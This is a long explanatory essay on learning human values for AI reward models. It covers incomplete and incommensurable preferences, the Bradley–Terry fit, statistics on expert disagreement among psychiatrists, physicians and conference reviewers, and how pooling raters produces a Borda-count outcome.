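Collecting more comparisons of the same kind is an inefficient way to find the mistake, because only one pair in a hundred bears on it. Asking about pairs on which the rules disagree takes far fewer comparisons. If the doctor sees 20 pairs like the last one, she should choose the kinder reply about 18 times under Rule 1 and about twice under Rule 2. The same approach works for kidneys. Someone who counts every dependent will usually favour a patient with four over an otherwise identical patient with one, while someone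 who cares only whether a patient has any dependents will have no preference.

To choose such pairs, a developer has to suspect the right rule first. Interviews can help with this, even if people's explanations are unreliable, because each explanation suggests a rule that further choices can test. Keswani and colleagues recommend adding short interviews to surveys for this reason. They also suggest the matching method described earlier. A developer could ask the doctor how kind a reply with a safety mark of 2 would have to be to equal one with a 5. Her number might not agree with her choices, or she might refuse to give one because no amount of kindness would be enough.

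## Can every value be placed on one scale?

A doctor may say that no amount of kindness can make up for an unsafe reply. She can still rank any two replies by comparing their safety first and using kindness only to break ties. If she scores safety and kindness in whole numbers from 0 to 10, then 11 × safety + kindness gives the same ranking, because one extra point for safety adds 11 to the total and kindness can add at most 10.

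But she may refuse to name a number because she thinks that neither reply is better and that they aren't equally good either. Unlike someone with a non-attitude, she has considered the question and rejected all three answers. That would violate completeness, the assumption that of any two items, one is better or they are equally good. Any single scale assumes completeness, since of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* points out that without completeness, numbers can't represent even the order of the items, let alone the distances between them.

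### The small-improvement argument

In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. After much thought, she judges that neither career would be better for her. If the lawyer's salary then goes up by $1,000 a year, she still doesn't think the legal career is better. But if the two careers had been exactly equal, the extra money would have made the legal career better.

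Call the legal career A, the better-paid version A+ and the musical career B. The argument then runs:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either, and completeness fails.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Luce published a version of the argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives a version that doesn't depend on a verdict about any particular pair. The legal career is clearly worse than the musical one if the lawyer's salary is low enough, and clearly better if it is high enough. If a single dollar can never turn "worse" into "better", some salary in between must make it neither. The careers can't be equal at that salary, because then 50 cents less would make the legal career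 worse and 50 cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would turn "worse" into "better".

Comparisons like this also arise in medicine. In *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz mention the question of whether deafness or muteness reduces a person's health more, and they doubt that further study or expert advice would settle it.

### Ignorance, incomparability, vagueness or parity?

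One reply is that premise 1 is false and we don't know which career is better. The best reason for this view is that the argument works only for very different items, which are the ones we would expect people to misjudge. Chang answers with a case where ignorance seems unlikely because the person is judging her own taste. She tries a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. This is a good answer for drinks but a weaker one for careers, because she can't try both.

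Raz accepts the argument and concludes that the careers are incomparable, so no comparison between them is true. He has a separate reason to believe in incomparability. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it means to have such a relationship, and that the indignation doesn't show that companionship is worth more. Chang objects that incomparability would then depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

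John Broome thinks the comparison is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle whether they are. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. This view is attractive because "better" almost certainly has borderline cases, which may explain the example on their own. Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability, but his argument relies on a principle to which several philosophers have found counterexamples.

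Chang replies that we can settle borderline cases arbitrarily. If we had to classify a half-bald man as bald or not bald, we could toss a coin and there would be nothing left to argue about. But if we tossed a coin to decide whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, people could still give reasons for thinking the result wrong.

Ruth Chang argues that two items can be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, she imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi. Mozart is comparable to Talentlessi because he is clearly more creative. If one small difference can't make comparable artists incomparable, Mozart is also comparable to every sculptor further up the line, including Michelangelo.

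Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument resembles the argument that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains we remove, because removing a single grain never stops it being a heap. If "comparable" is vague, Chang's argument probably fails in the same way. If it is precise, there must be a sharp boundary somewhere, and anyone who believes in incomparability will say that it lies along the line of sculptors. This seems a serious problem for the claim that the artists are comparable, but it does not affect the small-improvement argument.

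If the woman is merely ignorant, each career has a place on the scale, and better information could reveal it. On the other three views, there may be no such place.

### What happens when people have to choose?

Suppose an annotation form doesn't let her say any of this. She picks A over B half the time and A+ over B half the time, but picks A+ over A 95% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the first two results imply that A and A+ each have the same value as B. A and A+ must then have the same value too, so the model predicts that she will pick A+ over A only half the time.

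She doesn't, so training settles for the nearest fit, as it did with the doctor's three replies.

| Comparison | Her choices | Best fit, pairs equally common | Best fit, A+ against A ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% | 78% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% | 78% |
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% | 92% |

The model contains a preference for A+ over B and another for B over A, neither of which came from the data. Adding more of the easy comparison strengthens both. If a developer used the middle column to train a careers-advice chatbot with a penalty strength of 1, its odds of recommending A+ over B would nearly double.

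*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that forced choices like these make current alignment methods flawed from the start and can make a fully rational person look only partly rational. Letting people declare a tie doesn't solve the problem. If she marks both A and A+ as tied with B, a model that treats ties as equal values will again move its estimates of A and A+ closer together.

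### Are similar things just easier to compare?

The same pattern can appear when a complete order certainly exists, as it does for areas. A rectangle 10 mm wide and 40 mm tall has an area of 400 square millimetres, one that is 1 mm taller has an area of 410, and a circle 22.7 mm across has an area of about 405. Most people could see which rectangle is larger by holding them side by side, but would have to guess whether either is larger than the circle. Their choices would look much like the woman's.

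Debreu described a related problem in 1960. Suppose someone is equally likely to choose a recording of a Debussy quartet or one of a Beethoven symphony, and a shop then adds a second recording of the symphony with a different conductor. The version of Bradley–Terry for three or more options gives each recording a third of the choices. But the new recording should draw choices mainly from the other Beethoven recording, leaving the quartet with about half.

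In 1969, Tversky and Russo studied how similarity affects choices between two options. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, proposed a theory that, for a given difference in value, two options are easier to compare when they share more features. The lawyer's two salaries differ in one number, while comparing law with music means weighing income, security, hours and much else. Shubatt and Yang report that their measures of difficulty predict errors and inconsistency in experiments on choices between two options.

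Thurstone's model can represent the similarity effect if the noise in similar items is correlated, meaning that they seem better or worse together. On a day when law appeals to someone choosing a career, both legal careers, A and A+, look good to her, so her mood hardly affects the comparison between them. Suppose A+, a career in music (B) and A have typical values of 1, 0.5 and 0. Suppose also that the perceived difference between the two legal careers has a standard deviation of 0.6, and the perceived difference between either of them and music has one of 20. The model then predicts that A+ beats A 95% of the time, A+ beats B 51% of the time and B loses to A 49% of the time. It would take about 10,000 comparisons of each pair to distinguish the last two figures from 50%.

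The pattern therefore doesn't prove that the careers are incomparable. Someone with a single scale and correlated noise would make almost the same choices, as would someone who ranks all three careers completely but puts music first on some days and last on others. Giving people more time to decide would provide better evidence. A person with a ruler will soon stop wavering about the rectangles and the circle. If the woman is just as undecided after months of research into the two careers, ignorance becomes a less plausible explanation, though this wouldn't distinguish incomparability from vagueness or parity.

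### More than one utility function

In economics, a utility function gives each option a number reflecting how much a person prefers it. The standard theory of choice under risk, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, assumes completeness. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory that leaves it out. He thought completeness was inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

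Without completeness, a utility function can still give preferred options higher numbers, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. We might give A, B and A+ the values 5, 5.5 and 6. A+ is better than A, but we can't infer from these values how B compares with either. This is a problem for reward models because training treats every difference in value as a preference. One of Aumann's theorems was false as stated, but in a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) showed that it holds under stronger assumptions, for example when a finite number of linear functions define the order.

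A later approach uses several utility functions at once. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved that some set of utility functions represents preferences exactly if the preferences meet the other standard assumptions and the set of possible outcomes meets a technical condition. One option is at least as good as another when every function in the set gives it at least as high an average utility. Two functions are enough for our example.

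| Career | Function that favours security | Function that favours music |
|---|---|---|
| A: lawyer | 7 | 3 |
| A+: lawyer with $1,000 more | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| B: clarinettist | 4 | 6 |

A+ scores higher than A on both functions, so it is better. B scores higher than both legal careers on one function and lower on the other, so neither legal career is better or worse than music. The functions can also settle choices that involve risk. Suppose a job as a music teacher scores 5 and 4. Neither A nor B scores higher than that on both functions, but a coin toss between them averages 5.5 and 4.5, so the coin toss is better than the teaching job.

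If a form forces her to choose between two careers, she might give the first function a random weight between 0 and 1, give the second function the rest, and pick the career with the higher total. She would then choose A over B 50% of the time, A+ over B 52% of the time, and A+ over A every time. If she occasionally slips when comparing A+ with A, these rates nearly match the figures we began with. So two utility functions with no fixed weighting can produce the same choices as one scale with correlated noise, and a learner can't distinguish the two from the choices alone.

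### What this would ask of a learner

To recover a set of utility functions, a developer first has to let people answer that neither option is better and that the two aren't equally good. From this answer, unlike "cannot judge", the developer can infer that at least two of the person's functions rank the pair in opposite ways.

The learner must also distinguish gaps in the person's preferences from gaps in its own knowledge of them. Many systems already track several possible reward functions while they gather evidence, assuming that one is right and that further answers should narrow them down. If the person's preferences are incomplete, some disagreement among the functions will remain however many questions she answers.

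Even perfect data wouldn't identify a unique list of functions. We could add the average of the table's two columns as a third function without changing any comparison, because whenever the first two functions agree, their average agrees with them. The set is unique only in a looser sense, so we can't infer how many considerations the person has by counting the functions.

Finally, the system needs a way to act when no option is best. It could pick any option that no other beats, but a series of such choices can leave the person worse off. It might exchange A+ for B, since neither is better, and later exchange B for A for the same reason. The person has then lost $1,000 a year through two steps that each looked acceptable. Broome's answer for people is that choosing music over law also means deciding against any worse legal career. A system could follow a similar rule by keeping a record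 of the options it has given up and rejecting any option worse than one of those.

### Should AI systems learn preferences at all?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply these arguments to AI. They object to treating human values as preferences that one reward function can represent. To illustrate what they call a preferential gap, they describe a person who can either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have incomplete preferences, and conclude that utility functions can only be approximate.

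Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately on each value, such as freedom and security. She then weighs the values against each other where she can, leaving some pairs unranked, and finally decides what to do. A developer using this model would try to learn the separate evaluations and the weighing, instead of only the final choice. They accept that choices alone may not contain enough information for this, and suggest that language models could supply some of the meaning of words like "helpful".

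They suggest representing the gaps by giving each option either several numbers, as in the table of careers, or an interval. If each career's interval runs from its lowest to its highest number, A covers 3 to 7 and A+ covers 3.1 to 7.1. A rule that ranks one option above another only when their intervals don't overlap would not rank A+ above A, even though A+ is better. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that intervals can't represent parity either.

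Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that a single reward function is compact and gives an answer in new situations. They also accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against each other. A developer who only needs to know whether a reply mentions warning signs may never encounter a preferential gap, but one who trains a general assistant to advise on careers or emigration probably will.

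For such assistants, they recommend replacing the user's preferences with standards for the role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) agrees that choices can't reveal a person's values in a hard case. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may have had no preference between them, and the record of the choice won't show that. But the paper argues that standards for a role don't avoid the problem, because they can be incommensurable too. A medical chatbot might have to be both candid and comforting, and when a frightened patient asks a question, one honest answer could be more candid and another more comforting. The people who wrote the standards would then face the doctor's difficulty, unless they had agreed in advance how to choose.

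## In which fields do experts agree?

A developer who can't get a consistent answer from one doctor may ask several, hoping that whatever they agree on is more than one person's habit. Inter-rater reliability measures how much different judges agree when rating the same items, beyond what chance would produce. It differs from test–retest stability, because two doctors can each repeat their own answers perfectly and still always disagree with each other.

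### How to measure agreement

Suppose the doctor scores replies A, B and C at 7, 5 and 3, while a stricter colleague gives them 5, 3 and 1. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies themselves:

ICC = V_replies / (V_replies + V_judges + V_rest)

V_replies measures how much the replies differ, and V_judges measures how much the judges differ in overall strictness. V_rest covers everything else, such as one judge's particular dislike of one reply. The replies average 6, 4 and 2, so V_replies is 4. The judges average 5 and 3, so V_judges is 2. V_rest is zero because the colleague always scores two points lower. The ICC is 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67. If the developer averages the two scores for each reply, the variance due to the judges halves and the ICC rises to 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80.

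Another common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, compares the gaps between scores for the same reply with the gaps between scores drawn at random from the whole set. It equals 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when two scores for one reply are as far apart as two random scores. In the table, the colleague is always two points stricter, but the replies become more alike from row to row.

| The doctor's scores | The colleague's scores | ICC, one judge | ICC, average of both | Alpha |
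|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 5, 3 | 5, 3, 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 6, 5, 4 | 4, 3, 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 6, 6, 5 | 4, 4, 3 | 0.14 | 0.25 | −0.36 |

Psychologists often call an ICC below 0.40 poor and one of at least 0.75 excellent, and Krippendorff advised against relying on data with an alpha below 0.67. By those standards the doctors in the last row hardly agree, yet they rank the replies identically in every row.

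### Where expertise can develop

Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that we can trust an expert's intuition when the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Shanteau (1992) had similarly argued that experts do best on tasks that they can break into parts, that have standards for checking an answer, and that give regular feedback. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarises both accounts and contrasts such tasks with long-range political forecasting, where Tetlock found that expertise tends to fail.

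When the doctor suspects meningitis, she soon learns from a laboratory test whether she was right. After many such patients, she and her colleagues have learned that the same signs matter, because they have all had feedback on the same disease. She gets much less feedback on her written replies, and if one frightens a patient into going to hospital, she may never hear what happened next.

Feedback can teach experts what a reply leads to, but not how much each result matters. Suppose an expert learns that her reply led a patient to lose three nights' sleep but see a specialist two days sooner. No later event can settle whether the earlier appointment was worth the lost sleep, just as none can settle which of several patients should have priority.

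Agreement therefore has a different role in the two cases. If all but one of a panel agree about meningitis, a laboratory test can still show that the dissenter was right. If the panel agrees that the lost sleep was worth it, we have nothing outside the experts' judgement to check it against. Most ratings of AI replies mix the two. To rate how harmful a reply is, a rater has to predict what the reader will do and judge how bad that would be.

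### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. Its organisers have twice sent about a tenth of the papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

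| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Splits expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |

In both years, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2021 figures slightly overstate agreement, because they count as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27%.

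For yes-or-no decisions like these, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to that expected by chance. For 2021 that gives 1 − 23.0/35.1, or 0.34. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is rare. In 2021 one committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees agreed on 96% of the papers, nearly all of them papers that neither had flagged, but kappa was only 0.11.

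The reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the best. In 2021 the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, with three in common. Cortes and Lawrence found that the 2014 scores predicted later citations for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, but not for accepted ones. Citations measure influence more than quality, and any link is harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores differ less.

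Cortes and Lawrence also split the variance in reviewers' scores into three parts: 1.28 from what a paper's reviewers shared, 0.24 from differences in strictness and 1.27 from individual opinion. The ICC for one reviewer is therefore 1.28/2.79, or 0.46. After a correction for strictness, the average scores of two committees with three reviewers each should correlate at about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. One likely reason is that reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper, so part of what they share is specific to their committee.

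In a survey for the 2021 conference, co-authors disagreed about the relative merits of their joint papers roughly a third of the time, so unfamiliarity with the work doesn't fully explain why experts disagree.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

People working in mental health get much less feedback than people working in a laboratory. The effects of a conversation can take months to appear, and someone who reads a single AI reply never meets the person who received it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts would agree anyway.

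The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users about problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and varied how severe each problem was and how directly the user described it. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered 90 messages. In a 90-minute calibration session, three certified psychiatrists went through the scoring guide, practised on other examples and discussed their differences. Each then independently scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written them.

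| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Alpha | Average scores from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82, 3.54, 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33, 3.96, 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32, 3.94, 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28, 3.78, 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19, 3.65, 2.94 |
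| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42, 3.76, 3.69 |
| Practical help and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20, 3.73, 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94, 3.72, 3.54 |

Every figure for a single psychiatrist is poor by the usual standard, and averaging all three lifts none of the qualities above "fair".

Jafari and colleagues report that psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On replies about suicidal thoughts, a psychiatrist's score lay 0.598 points from the three psychiatrists' average, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 0.14 points. Scores on replies about hallucinations lay slightly further from the average, at 0.602, but seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm.

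After the scoring, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was lenient with replies that couldn't. B worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not try again. C emphasised that a reply suited to one cultural community might be wrong for another, and that an AI system can't know how isolated its user is. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that their disagreement isn't measurement error.

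Experts A and C seem to disagree about what an AI system owes its users, and the best evidence is their scores for boundaries. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, because almost none of them reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

But the scoring guide probably widened the gap. Under the guide, a reply earns a 4 only if it clearly states the AI's role and gives a referral where the user needs one. A reply earns a 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that sends the user to a doctor without mentioning that it comes from an AI fits neither description. If the guide had included separate questions on whether the reply contained a disclaimer and whether it recommended professional help, A and C might well have agreed on nearly every reply, though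 they would still have disagreed about how much the disclaimer matters.

Some of the statistics are also weaker evidence of opposition between the psychiatrists than they seem. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha for boundaries as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But a steady difference in strictness alone can produce a negative alpha, as it did for the two doctors who ranked every reply identically. Jafari and colleagues also point out that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies.

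The harm scores are harder to interpret. In Jafari and colleagues' scoring guide, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C, whose harm scores were the highest, considered the replies the safest unless C reversed the scale. Jafari and colleagues instead take C's high scores to mean that C perceived the most danger. All three averages are around 4 or higher, which suggests that most replies looked harmless. When replies differ so little, we should expect a low ICC even from experts who broadly agree.

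The panel consisted of three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. Each scored each reply once, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from psychiatrists who would have scored the same reply differently a second time. The interviews can't rule out this inconsistency, because people sometimes construct their reasons afterwards. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. The result shows that trained experts with a shared guide can disagree this much, but not how often they do.

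### General medicine

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how AI systems answer health questions. Physicians judged whether replies met particular criteria, on matters such as referring emergencies and asking for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians, usually two for each case. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree 35% of the time. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.36, close to the figure for the conference committees.

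Unlike the psychiatrists, these physicians differed little in overall strictness. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in answers, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians' reactions to particular cases and to their inconsistency. That overstates the disagreement, because their calculation has no separate term for the case. The 81.8% therefore includes real differences in quality between replies, on which the physicians may have agreed.

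Much of the disagreement could still come from experts being inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so we can't use it to measure how consistent each physician is.

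Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians had separately labelled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

| Kind of question | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference to disagreement, perhaps because physicians can agree that a question is open and that a good reply should admit it. When the patient's age is missing, though, one physician may picture a healthy 25-year-old and another a frail 80-year-old. Psychiatrist B described the same problem to Jafari and colleagues. But the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

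Agreement among physicians also depends on what they judge. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), pairs of medical experts reached an alpha of 0.93 when they judged pairs of references and passages, but only 0.51 when they judged whether statements were factual. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians who marked answers as correct or incorrect agreed 84% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.61. Five experts who scored answers to cases in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) were most consistent about diagnosis and least consistent about instructions for taking the medicine.

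### Empathy, news sources and teaching

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three communication experts assessed 200 conversations in which one human supported another. They answered 21 questions from four sets of guidelines. Their agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.29 to 0.78, with a median of 0.55.

The questions with high agreement were mostly about things a reader can point to in the text. Weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.77 for whether the supporter gave practical advice and 0.76 for whether they explored the other person's experience. It was only 0.29 for whether the response communicated an understanding of that person's feelings. Jafari and colleagues' single empathy score combined warmth, validation and freedom from judgement, so the psychiatrists had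 more to disagree about.

Goldfarb and colleagues report higher agreement about the news. Most of them work at Forum AI, which builds automated evaluations from expert judgements. The team interviewed senior experts about how they assess AI replies, wrote standards based on their reasoning, and had two other experts apply them independently. Alpha was 0.83 for sorting sources into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and 0.69 for whether a source was state-controlled. It was 0.72 for whether a reply was politically neutral and 0.65 for which way it leaned.

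The 0.83 measures the two experts' agreement on what kind of source something is, which is mostly a question of fact. They never had to agree on how much better a scholarly source is than a commercial one, which is a value judgement. That judgement is built into a formula from the expert panel, which converts the labels into a mark out of 100.

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, from factual accuracy to pacing. When they worked alone, their scores had an alpha of 0.38.

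### Comparing the fields

| What the experts judged | Judges per item | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of news source | 2 | Alpha | 0.83 |
| Political neutrality of a reply | 2 | Alpha | 0.72 |
| Whether medical statements are factual | 2 | Alpha | 0.51 |
| Empathic communication, 21 questions | 3 | Alpha | 0.29 to 0.78 |
| Teaching videos, ten qualities | 12 | Alpha | 0.38 |
| Mental health replies, eight qualities | 3 | Alpha | −0.20 to 0.21 |
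| The same mental health replies | 3 | ICC, one judge | 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Answers in traditional Chinese medicine | 5 | ICC, average of five | 0.75 to 0.94 |
| Clinical answers in German, correct or not | At least 2 | Kappa | 0.61 |
| Health replies against set criteria | Usually 2 | Kappa, estimated | 0.36 |
| Machine-learning papers, accept or reject | 2 committees | Kappa, estimated | 0.34 |

The figures in the table aren't directly comparable across fields, because those for Chinese medicine describe the average of five experts. A single expert's ICC works out at between 0.37 and 0.76. That is still above the psychiatrists' range, but the gap is much smaller than in the table.

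Different measures of agreement can also give conflicting results for the same data. In *MedTutor* (2026), three radiologists rated teaching material that an AI system had written. For one model's material, alpha was −0.23, which suggests very poor agreement, yet 94% of the ratings were within a point of each other. Borgohain and Mariathas mention another measure, macro-F1, on which physicians in HealthBench scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme. The lowest score, 0.57, is only slightly above the 0.5 that two physicians would get if they answered at random but said "met" equally often.

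Measured agreement depends as much on the choice of items as on the choice of measure. Goldfarb and colleagues added examples from rare categories, which tends to raise alpha, while Jafari and colleagues used capable models' replies, few of which were obviously harmful. The Chinese medicine experts agreed more about AI answers than about doctors' answers (ICCs of 0.90 and 0.67 for prescriptions), perhaps only because the AI answers varied more in quality.

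Comparisons within a study avoid most of these problems, because the experts and the measure stay the same. Agreement was 0.93 and 0.51 among the medical experts, and 0.76 and 0.29 among the communication experts. In both cases, it seems to fall when experts have to infer something from the text rather than identify what it contains. The field may matter less than how much of the question a reader can check in the text.

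Mathematics and programming are missing from the table. Software can check whether proofs and code are correct, but not whether a proof is illuminating or code is pleasant to maintain. Comparable figures for how much experts agree about those qualities are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from Deep Funding, whose jurors often disagreed about which of two similarly important software projects was more valuable.

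### Do rubrics and adjudication recover a shared judgement?

If experts agree more after a developer rewrites the instructions, they may have already shared a judgement that an unclear question hid, or they may be applying a judgement that the new instructions gave them.

Adding missing facts is the most convincing way to recover a judgement. If two doctors disagree because they picture different patients, stating the patient's age lets each report the judgement she would already have made about that patient. The HealthBench results suggest this would help, although nobody added the missing details and asked again. The criteria about seeking context were also the most disputed, so they may account for part of the effect.

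A rubric, or written scoring guide, can clear up misunderstandings in the same way, but it can also settle a question of value in advance. Under Goldfarb and colleagues' standards, a reply isn't neutral if it refuses a user's request to argue for a position. Two experts who follow that rule will agree about such a reply even if one of them privately thinks refusing is neutral. The alpha of 0.72 shows that experts can apply the standards consistently, but not that they would have chosen them. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that reasonable people could set different standards.

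They also revise a standard when alpha falls below 0.67. This finds ambiguous wording, but it favours standards that are easy to judge consistently. A developer who applied the same rule to the empathy questions would keep the one about practical advice and feel pressure to drop or simplify the one about understanding, which may matter more to the person in distress.

Calibration sessions raise a similar doubt, because experts who talk for long enough may converge on a common view, and their scores would then measure conformity. Jafari and colleagues chose not to extend their sessions for this reason. The 2021 conference experiment supports this concern. After the first reviews, reviewers read the authors' responses and discussed the papers, but the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two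 reached opposite decisions.

Experts can also agree more after seeing an AI system's opinion. In the study by Dong and colleagues, raters first scored videos alone, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons and could change their own scores. Agreement (alpha) rose from 0.38 to 0.50, but the average error against the raters' original consensus fell by no more than 0.1 points on a five-point scale. No group rescored the videos without the AI judge, so practice may explain some of the change.

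The AI judge sometimes caught factual errors that the raters missed. For example, all 12 raters accepted one video's explanation as essentially correct, although it placed the copying of DNA in an early stage of cell division. Anyone can check in a textbook that cells copy their DNA before division begins, so correcting the raters brings them closer to the answer they were trying to give.

Adjudication, in which a further expert resolves disagreements, works well for mistakes of this kind. Goldfarb and colleagues use it for every disputed label. When experts disagree more fundamentally, the team consults a larger group and takes a majority vote if that group can't agree either. The vote produces a usable label, but the outvoted experts still hold their original view. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to preserve such ambiguity in future work.

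Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication could have helped their psychiatrists, since one of them would have had to abandon a clinical philosophy. They seem right about the disclaimer itself, but an adjudicator could at least have established that A and C were answering different halves of the same question. That would have narrowed the dispute from hundreds of scores to one rule. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, then keeping the scores from each approach separate.

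Comparing independent panels, as Sempere proposed for the grants, would help show whether a judgement was recovered from the experts or imposed on them. *ClinConsensus* (2026) had 90 mostly junior physicians and 45 mostly senior ones grade the same AI replies, and reports substantial but uneven agreement. But both groups used the same rubric, so this tests how physicians apply a rubric, not whether they would have written the same one. A stronger test would have each panel write its own rubric and score the replies with it.

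## What does a reward model learn when many judges are pooled?

When experts still disagree after the developer has clarified the question, the developer usually combines all their comparisons and trains one reward model on them. Suppose 100 doctors compare three replies to a patient. Sixty rank the replies A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Every doctor compares all three pairs and always answers according to their ranking.

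| Pair | Doctors who choose the first reply | Share that the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so it would win a majority vote against either. But B has the highest fitted Bradley–Terry value, 0.31 above A's and 1.55 above C's.

### A voting rule nobody chose

Training sets the values so that each reply's predicted total of wins matches its actual total. B won 140 comparisons (40 against A and 100 against C), A won 120 and C won 40. Raising a reply's value raises its predicted wins, so the reply with the most wins must get the highest value.

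The same totals come from the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that standard preference learning follows this rule whenever there is hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input. Here the hidden context is which doctor answered. In other cases it could be the criterion an annotator had in mind, or her mood. The proof assumes that every pair of replies is equally likely to be compared and that the model can give any reply any value.

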